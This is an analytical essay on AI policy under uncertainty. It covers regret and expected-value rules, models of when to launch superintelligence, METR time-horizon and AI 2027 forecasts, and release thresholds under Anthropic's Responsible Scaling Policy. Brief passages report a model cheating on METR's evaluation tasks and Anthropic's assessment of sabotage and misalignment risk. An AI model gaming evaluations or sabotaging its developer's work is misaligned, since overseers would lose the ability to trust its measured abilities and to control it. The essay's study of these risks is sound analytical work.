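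Adding a policy can also change how minimax regret ranks the existing policies. Suppose a new policy D has payoffs of −60 under model 1 and 140 under model 2. Its largest regret is 160, so the government rejects it. But D raises the best payoff under model 2, which increases C's largest regret to 95 while B's stays at 90. Adding D therefore puts B ahead of C, even though D is not chosen. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard to the regret measures that users of Robust Decision Making usually apply for this reason. They add that an outcome such as a planet hostile to life is catastrophic even if no available policy could have prevented it.

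The government has to choose the fixed standard, however, and that choice can change which policy it prefers. If it raises the standard from 50 to 65, A meets it over 23% of the range and C over only 20%, so the government would choose A, even though A has the lowest worst-case payoff.

### Does robustness add anything to expected value?

Mogensen and Thorstad raise the deeper objection that saying C does well over 80% of the range requires a way to measure the range. Counting every value of *p* equally seems to treat them all as equally likely. In that case *p* averages 0.5, so the government has a single probability and can maximize expected value.

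They offer the possible reply that if the evidence really is vague, no value of *p* is the true one, so measuring the range doesn't assign a probability to anything. They are unsure how many readers this will persuade. The reply doesn't help when analysts count possible futures, as is usual in Robust Decision Making, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

The original table doesn't separate the two views, because C has the highest expected value for most probabilities, and anyone who considers both models credible would choose it without a special rule. Suppose instead that C's payoff were only 30 under either model. C would still have the best worst-case payoff and the smallest maximum regret, and it would be the only policy with a payoff of at least 30 under both models. But for every value of *p*, either A or B would have a higher expected value than C. A government that chose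 at random, with a 1/4 chance of A and a 3/4 chance of B, would have an expected payoff of 32.5 under either model.

Someone who still prefers C disagrees with expected value theory. She might say that a country makes this choice only once, and that an average of 32.5 doesn't help if the draw picks A and model 2 is right. A defender of expected value can answer that she is giving up expected value for certainty across the models, and should say how much that certainty is worth to her. The original version of C is so attractive partly because people can choose it without answering that question.

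A Bayesian would average over the models and update their weights as evidence comes in. Suppose the models start at even odds, and an event happens that had a probability of 60% under model 1 and 20% under model 2. The probability of model 1 rises to 75%, and C remains the best policy. A second such event would raise it to 90%, and the government should switch to A. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad cite, similarly advises making the best estimates available and maximizing expected value in climate policy.

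Averaging uses all the models and allows for learning, but only from events that the models predict differently. Models of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may offer few such events before someone builds it, so the weights could stay close to the first guess. Averaging also leaves out any model that nobody has thought of. A government can partly protect itself by reporting the range of weights over which each policy is best, and by distrusting a policy that is best only in a narrow range.

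### Effects whose direction nobody knows

Some consequences are even harder to weigh. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) discusses cluelessness, in which people don't know an action's long-term effects or how likely they are. Helping someone across the street might change who is born generations later, but there is no more reason to expect that it will lead to a dictator's birth than that it will prevent one. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and argues that such effects cancel out. In complex cluelessness, people have evidence on both sides and don't know how to weigh it.

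Slowing AI belongs in the complex category. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a delay could give researchers time to reduce the danger, but could also move the work to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. Putting precise numbers on these effects doesn't remove the difficulty, because if enough future lives are at stake, the best choice may depend on whether a probability is 10⁻¹⁴ or 10⁻¹⁶, and nobody can tell those apart by judgement.

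Thorstad and Mogensen defend making everyday decisions, such as when to get up, with simple rules that ignore distant effects. They accept that large decisions aimed at the long-term future should be difficult and demanding. A government can't use their argument to justify ignoring what happens after a pause, but it can reasonably give more weight to effects whose direction it can defend.

### Economic models of when to build advanced AI

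In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society chooses how long to run an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but also carries a constant annual risk of extinction. Society should stop when

value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption = growth rate ÷ annual extinction risk

In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times annual consumption per person. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose. How quickly it rises depends on how fast the value of extra income falls. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, welfare has an upper limit, however high income rises.

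The table shows how long society should run the AI. The results for 1% and 2% are Jones's, and the others follow from the same equations.

| Annual extinction risk | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years | 11 years |
| 1% | 40 years | 4.5 years |
| 1.5% | 7 years | 11 months |
| 2% | 0 | 0 |

At 1% risk and logarithmic utility, society accepts a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. At 2% risk, society should never start. Jones says that he made up both risk figures, and that the range of uncertainty surely includes them. Errors in the calculation can matter too. In a forum post also called *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to cover pauses, but later reported that a coding error had produced wrong answers. With the error corrected, a pause was optimal in some cases.

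Jones finds that society should accept much larger risks if AI also helps people live longer. That benefit is central to Bostrom's model, which counts only people alive today. In the model, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if a launch succeeds, while a failed launch kills everyone. Launching at once therefore gives them more expected years of life than never launching, unless the chance of failure is above 97%.

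Waiting may do better still if safety research reduces the risk each year. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which that risk falls, *m*₀ is the current annual death rate of 1/40 and *m*₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400. If the logarithm is negative, the best delay is zero. The table gives the best delay for an initial risk of 50%, with each row adding an assumption to the ones above it.

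| Assumption | No safety progress | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | none | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years count 3% less per year | never launch | 29 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | none | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

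The recommendation hardly changes if researchers can halve the risk every year, but if they make little or no progress, it switches between launching at once and waiting for decades or forever. A government using this model would therefore learn more from better evidence on the pace of safety research than from debating discount rates.

### Comparing delays across several futures

A government can test a few delays against several possible futures, as in Robust Decision Making, instead of picking one row and column. The next table uses Bostrom's formula, without discounting, to calculate expected remaining years of life per person under three delays.

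| Initial risk and safety progress | Launch now | Wait 5 years | Wait 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling 1% a year | 1,330 | 1,181 | 658 |
| 5%, falling 50% a year | 1,330 | 1,238 | 682 |
| 50%, falling 1% a year | 700 | 653 | 438 |
| 50%, falling 50% a year | 700 | 1,221 | 682 |

This time the rules disagree. Launching now is best in three of the four futures and has the best worst-case result. Waiting five years has the smallest maximum regret, 149 years compared with 521 for launching now, and the highest average if the futures are equally likely. It also has a higher expected value than launching now as long as the last future has a probability above about 16% and the other three are equally likely. The case for a five-year wait depends on taking seriously the possibility that AI is very dangerous now and that researchers could quickly make it safer.

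The best policy also depends on whose lives count. Suppose the government cares only about whether humanity survives, and ignores threats other than AI. In the third future, the chance of survival is 50% with an immediate launch, 52% after five years and 63% after thirty. Waiting thirty years is now the best of the three options in every future, although it was the worst in every future when only people alive today counted.

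*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) models the decision from humanity's point of view and treats other threats to its survival as the risk of waiting. If those threats had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and safety research cut AI risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch would be when AI risk had fallen to about 1%. At the same pace of research, Bostrom's undiscounted formula favors launching at 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, the delay would be about 38 years in Binder's model and 9 in Bostrom's. The two models have almost the same mathematics, so most of this difference would remain even with better data on AI. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

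Deciding how much to spend on safety may be easier than deciding how long to wait. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes the development of AI as given. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over a decade, half of that risk is avoidable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

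Halving the extinction risk lowers that figure to 8.3%. The same equations imply that spending should be zero if the risk is below about 0.24%, or if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the avoidable risk. The best budget is as sensitive to the assumptions as the best delay. But Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even when he ignores future generations. A government could accept that society should spend more on safety without trusting any one estimate of how much.

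### Keeping options open

Some proposals keep both fast development and a long ban possible instead of choosing between them. In the first table, the government expects 57.5 from C at even odds. If it could wait and learn which model was right before choosing A or B, it would expect 80, so waiting is worthwhile if the government loses less than 22.5 by doing so.

Weaker evidence may be worth nothing. If the evidence identified the right model three times out of four, the probability of model 1 would move to 75% or 25%, and C would be the best policy either way. Evidence that was right nine times out of ten would be worth 12.5. Waiting for evidence is therefore useful only if the government could plausibly see something that would change its decision, and would then act on it.

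In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI without restricting it much yet. They recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and the capacity to test models before release. They argue that these measures would cost taxpayers money but place only negligible burdens on companies. Building this capacity looks robust, because testers would be useful to a government whether it later wanted to slow AI down or wanted good grounds for letting it continue.

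However, the proposal postpones the decision about pace while AI development continues. If a dangerous system arrived before the government had clear evidence, the government might no longer be able to stop it. Winter and Bullock warn that governments will be too late if they start building capacity only once the risks are unmistakable. Waiting that long could also make it too late to slow development.

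Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to preserve long-term options without slowing AI. To reduce the danger that a race between states leads to war, they propose making the American AI sector more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. This could help whether the United States or a rival builds advanced AI first, but it would probably help less against a system that its own developer couldn't control.

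A pause keeps options open because a government can launch an AI system later but can't undo a disastrous launch. Bostrom describes several ways a pause could close options instead. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might reject a later pause that they needed. If chips and algorithms kept improving, development could jump ahead when the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent. The people in charge are usually neither very old nor very ill, so they might prefer to wait longer each time the launch date arrived.

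Bostrom suggests moving quickly until advanced AI is technically possible, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to progress fastest during that pause, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one version of his model, they test the system repeatedly, and the results determine when the government launches it. The government launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing.

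The plan works only if developers can stop when the rewards for continuing are highest. A company with a lead could use it to take extra precautions, but Bostrom notes that leads currently last only a few months. If two countries were level, he suggests that both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. If Bostrom is wrong about the burst of safety progress, such a short pause would achieve little. Faster development beforehand would also have left less time for the slower research the government would then need.

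## Forecasting AI capabilities for planning

A pause or a new safeguard is useful only if it comes in time. Suppose a laboratory needs nine months to build stronger defences against hackers, and wants them ready before its models can do programming work unaided that would take an expert a month. It has to estimate when its models will reach that level. It could extend a trend line from past models, which requires two numbers, a current level and a growth rate. Or it could build a structural model, which simulates the causes of progress, such as computing power, research staff and AI's help with the research.

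### Shop sales and flu

Since 1982, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have run the M competitions, in which entrants forecast many time series, such as monthly sales, without seeing the outcomes. Spiliotis (2020), in *M5 accuracy competition*, likens such contests to experiments in the hard sciences. In the early rounds, simple statistical methods did at least as well as complicated ones. One such method is exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. In the 2018 round, M4, most pure machine-learning entries did poorly, though the winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network.

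Machine learning clearly won the M5 forecasting competition in 2020, a result that *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023) describes as the opposite of what earlier competitions had found. Entrants forecast 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart, from single products in single shops up to company totals. Fairly straightforward machine-learning models improved on the benchmark forecasts by up to about 20%. The winning method still used a simple rule, averaging several of these models with equal weights.

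Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) found that a simpler rule was more accurate. The rule predicts that this week's share will equal the share in the most recent week on record. The test ran from 2007 to 2015, according to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*. Google's algorithm underestimated the spread of flu during the 2009 swine flu outbreak, and Google updated it three times before closing it in 2015.

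Walmart's data suited a complex model. Thousands of related products share the same weekly patterns and holidays, so a model can use data on one product to help forecast another. Shoppers' habits also change little over the four weeks entrants had to forecast. By contrast, Flu Trends had only one national series to predict, and an out-of-season outbreak changed the relationship between searches and illness.

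The one-number rule may have won the flu comparison because it adapts quickly, though, rather than because it is simple. Jennifer Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, warns against confusing simplicity with adaptability. The rule updates every week with the latest official figure, while Google left its algorithm unchanged for long stretches. A complex model that also used each week's figure might have done as well, so the study is better evidence for frequent updating than for using a single number.

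AI progress is closer to the flu case, because there are only a few dozen leading models, and tests and training methods keep changing. But repeating the last value would predict poorly a year ahead, because models keep improving. Katsikopoulos and colleagues offer a more suitable rule in their *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, which is to assume that the latest trend will continue.

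### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend line in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human completion time rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

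A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who knew the code would probably be faster.

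The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. In January, METR (2026) added new tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements again, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

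Individual values are much less certain than the trend. Only five of the 228 earlier tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so a few successes could greatly change a strong model's score. The values also depend on how METR counts cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

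In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of four months, that shift equals nearly five months of progress.

Even if AI time horizons double at a steady rate, AI ability may not be improving steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises with length beyond 30 minutes. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between 3 and 30 minutes, horizons would have grown quickly without an equally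 large gain in ability.

### The model behind AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That was their most likely year, though their median forecasts were later. The timelines model published with it used time horizons as follows:

1. Start with the horizon of the best model at 80% reliability, then about 15 minutes.
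2. Guess what horizon an AI would need to replace the best programmers at an AI company.
3. Choose a doubling time, and decide whether it stays constant or shrinks. In the faster-than-exponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
4. Speed up progress as AI does more of the research.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with different guesses, to get a range of dates.

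A second version predicted when AI would master a set of machine-learning research tasks, then added time for each gap between those tasks and real work.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objecting mainly to the accelerating curve. METR's chart had only about a dozen models, and curves of several shapes could fit them while giving very different dates.

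An invented example shows how large the difference can be. A laboratory has measured five models over two years and fits two curves to the results. The horizon doubles every six months on the steady curve, while on the accelerating curve the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Month | Measured | Steady curve | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
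| 0 | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| 6 | 29 min | 30 min | 27 min |
| 12 | 55 min | 60 min | 52 min |
| 18 | 115 min | 120 min | 107 min |
| 24 | 240 min | 240 min | 240 min |

Both curves come within 10% of every measurement. The next table shows how many months after the last measurement each would reach three targets.

| Target | Steady curve | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (two working days) | 12 | 9 |
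| 160 hours (a working month) | 32 | 20 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 54 | 28 |

The forecasts are three months apart for the nearest target and more than two years apart for the furthest. If the first doubling on the accelerating curve takes *D* months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take *D*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*D*, months, which is 70 months here. The curve passes every possible target within 70 months of the start, so the choice of curve determines much of the forecast regardless of the target.

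Waiting a year would not be enough to distinguish the steady curve from the accelerating one, because horizon measurements are too imprecise. The steady curve would then predict a horizon of 16 hours and the accelerating curve about 30, but METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, acknowledged mistakes in the model but defended the possibility of acceleration. The authors relied mainly on arguments other than the fit. They argued that going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may take many new skills, while someone who can finish a one-year project can probably finish a two-year one. They also argued that an AI able to do every task people can do, whatever its length, would have no finite horizon, so the curve must eventually bend upwards.

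This is a good reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it doesn't show when the acceleration would start or how strong it would be, and the forecast dates depend on both. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, whose growth rate rises over time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) later listed disagreement about the curve's shape among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. Another was that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to automate coding.

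### Forecasts that have come due

GPT-5 gave an early test of the AI 2027 forecast. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted that its time horizon at 80% reliability was 25 minutes. Another user replied that the accelerating line on the AI 2027 graph reached four hours by the end of the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later explained in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the published line contained an error. Horizons had grown at 66% of the pace of that line but 104% of the pace of a central run of the actual model. The model did well, though a steady curve might have done as well over so short a period.

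Across all the scenario's numerical predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. A forecast of no change would have been off by 2.5 points instead of 10.5. By the end of the year the best score was 81%, which would have put the no-change forecast off by 9 points, so its advantage lasted only a few months.

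A causal argument also failed in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing fairly good reasons to expect very fast progress, because companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and making much larger training runs. On this view, horizons might reach 8 hours by August. The companies did scale up, but horizons grew only somewhat faster than before, with no large jump.

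Trend lines have also produced forecasts that were too low. In January 2026 the best measured time horizon was about 5 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. A model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours appeared within weeks, and by November the best horizon was about a working week.

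Her mistake was mostly her choice of trend. Starting from 5 hours in November 2025, a doubling time of 196 days gives 18 hours a year later, while the 131 days that METR reported for models since 2023 gives about 35. The trend since 2023 was more accurate here, but it is easy to pick the right period in hindsight. A planner who has to choose in advance should calculate both and prepare for the earlier date.

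### The November 2026 update

In autumn 2026 METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

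The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, had by then replaced its original timelines model with a more detailed one. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's findings that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of occurring by November.

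They then made new forecasts of when an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Structural model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

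The structural model gives the earliest date because it includes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. The first three methods leave out that effect, and a trend line would miss it until it appeared in the measurements. But the model's date comes from the few simulated runs that matched METR's estimate, and the modelers had considered such runs unlikely. They also suspect that the model's structure or some of its parameters are wrong. When they required the runs to match an estimate for May as well, the forecast moved later.

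AI Futures Project's forecasters all now expect automated coding in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates hardly changed in August, then moved much earlier in November. A laboratory that had scheduled its safeguards by the August forecast would have had to redo its plans within three months.

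### What a trend line can miss

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, seems well suited to a trend line. The research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, and Epoch AI noted that this was above the earlier trend.

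At 14 points a year, five points is a little over four months of progress, so a planner using the trend would have been wrong by at most a few months. Some of the jump may be measurement error. Epoch AI's November newsletter gave the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, a score of 169, but Lee had given it 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, a three-point difference equal to about two and a half months of progress.

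A trend line on a single benchmark can fail much more badly. When ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best models scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The models' scores in March were all too close to zero to draw a useful trend line. The history of an older test, ARC-AGI-2, was a better guide. The best models' scores on it rose from about 3% in May 2025 to 95.8% in November 2026.

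Benchmarks can also overstate what models do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizons implied by METR's trend with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At 80% reliability, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the latest pace, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing more slowly than the trend. Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for employees on real tasks from Epoch's office, even though they had the two highest scores on Epoch's index.

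Progress is harder to plot as a trend on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is progress, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a growth rate.

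A planner should choose a capability measure whose tasks resemble the danger. Success at hacking is easy to check, so models can practise it heavily in training, and time horizons on checkable tasks are a reasonable guide to that danger. For the danger that AI will take over research, a laboratory should give more weight to how well its models do its own researchers' work.

### A trigger instead of a date

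Since forecasts for a few months ahead are much more reliable than forecasts for several years, the laboratory can tie the start of its preparations to a measured level instead of a calendar date. If capability doubles at a steady rate, it should start when the horizon reaches

dangerous level ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

In the opening example, the dangerous level is 160 hours and preparation takes nine months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the laboratory should start preparing at about 28 hours. If AI's help with research might shorten the doubling time to three months, it should start at 20 hours. Dividing that by 2.3, in case the measurements are too low, lowers the starting point to about 9 hours.

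GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 hours, is past all three levels. At the latest pace, 160 hours is about seven months away, so a laboratory that started building its defences now would finish two months late. It would have to build a smaller version first or delay the stronger model. Starting too early also has a downside, as with other safety margins.

Anthropic's policy has a trigger that is harder to apply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already has. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95%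 interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the estimate doesn't settle whether progress has doubled in speed. Estimating a growth rate also takes several models, and METR's estimate covers a year of progress. Preparations that must be finished by the time the speed doubles should begin at a smaller speed-up, such as 1.5 times, or at a level of capability that a single test can measure.

The laboratory should recalculate its trigger with every major model. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows by nearly 80% in three months, so a quarterly review could come too late. The laboratory should base the calculation on its own unreleased models where it can, because public measurements lag behind them.

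A structural model is useful for setting the shortest doubling time to prepare for, and it can also help identify what would speed up or slow progress. Based on the AI Futures Project's model, the laboratory could watch the share of research that AI does, since a rise there could speed up progress before benchmark scores reflect it. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would lengthen the doubling time if automation didn't make up for it. The laboratory can move its trigger down as soon as it sees signs of a speed-up, but it should wait for several new models to fall below the trend before moving it back up.

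## Deciding whether to release a model

After training a model, a laboratory has to decide whether to release it fully, with restrictions, or not at all. It can decide in advance how it will respond to each test result, or it can judge each model after seeing the evidence.

With a preset threshold, the laboratory works in this order:

1. Before training, it names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and chooses the test result that will count as having it.
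2. It lists the safeguards that any such model must have.
3. It tests the finished model.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, the laboratory adds the safeguards before release, or holds the model back until they are ready.

A case-by-case judgement leaves the choice of response until the end:

1. Staff list the ways in which the model could cause a catastrophe.
2. They collect evidence on what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how well the safeguards work.
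3. They write an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case is an argument of this kind for one system in one setting, with evidence behind each claim. A risk report covers a company's models more broadly.
4. Reviewers look for gaps, and executives decide.

In release decisions, the threshold is the simple rule. Case-by-case judgement corresponds to the fitted strategy because it depends on estimated risks, although these are often stated in words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers.

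### How likely must danger be?

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. A laboratory that adds safeguards to a harmless model has raised a false alarm, at a cost of *F* in delay and lost customers. If it releases a dangerous model without them, it has missed, at a cost of *M*. Adding the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving them out has an expected cost of *pM*. The laboratory should therefore add them when

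*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The loss from a miss is the harm the safeguards would have prevented, minus the loss from using them. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a miss, the laboratory should act when *p* is above 1%.

Suppose three assessors put *p* at 0.2%, 1% and 5%. The decision then turns on how the laboratory combines their estimates.

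| Method | Combined estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 0.2% | release as it is |
| Median | 1% | tie |
| Average | 2.1% | add safeguards |
| Highest estimate | 5% | add safeguards |
| Independent evidence, all started from 5% | 0.04% | release as it is |
| Independent evidence, all started from 0.1% | 52% | add safeguards |

The average is correct if the laboratory thinks each assessor is equally likely to have the right probability. Four-fifths of it comes from the most worried assessor, who would have to lower her estimate to 1.8% to bring the average down to the threshold. The median doesn't depend on how far her estimate is above the others, so it would still be 1% if she had said 90%.

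The last two rows assume that the assessors studied different evidence. If they all started from 0.1%, each of them found some cause for concern, and together their findings make danger more likely than not. If they all started from 5%, two of them found reassuring evidence and the third found nothing that changed her estimate. A laboratory that records only the final estimates can't distinguish these cases, so it should also ask where each assessor started and what changed her mind. It should choose the method before it sees the estimates, because a manager could use these three estimates to justify either decision.

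### Acting unless danger can be ruled out

A laboratory doesn't have to combine assessors' risk estimates if its rule is to add safeguards unless the evidence rules out danger. It still has to define "rules out", for example by requiring every credible estimate to be below 1%. Under that definition, one assessor's credible estimate of 5% is enough to require safeguards, even if all the others are below 1%.

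This guards against the worse mistake. If the true probability is 0.2%, adding the safeguards makes the average loss 0.8 higher than leaving them out. If it is 5%, leaving them out makes the average loss 4 higher. Evidence strong enough to satisfy the rule is rare, though. To rule out a 1% chance of harm with 95% confidence from past cases alone, a laboratory would need 299 comparable models that all proved harmless. The rule also becomes stricter as more people take part, since a larger group is more likely to include someone very worried.

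The rule is harder to defend when the response causes a large loss. Suppose no adequate safeguards exist, so the laboratory can only hold the model back, at a loss of 20. The harm is still 100, so the net loss from a miss is now 100 − 20, or 80. The action threshold rises to 20/(20 + 80), or 20%, which is above all three estimates. A laboratory that still insisted on ruling out a 1% chance would block a release that even the most worried assessor's estimate would justify.

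### Anthropic's if-then commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, and it would pause development and release if those safeguards were not ready. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely open.

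In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model could. The safeguards included classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers) and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Looking back on the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the commitment had pushed it to build better classifiers and that it had met the standard alone at reasonable cost. A "cannot rule it out" rule suits this case because the safeguards were a small burden compared with the possible harm.

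Tests then became less informative. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but the test results didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more. The trial's results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

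The same thing happened with AI research. Anthropic had promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do that work. According to Anthropic's (2026) record of its revisions, ruling out that ability had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

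The policy itself changed as follows:

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Pause if safeguards are not ready, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
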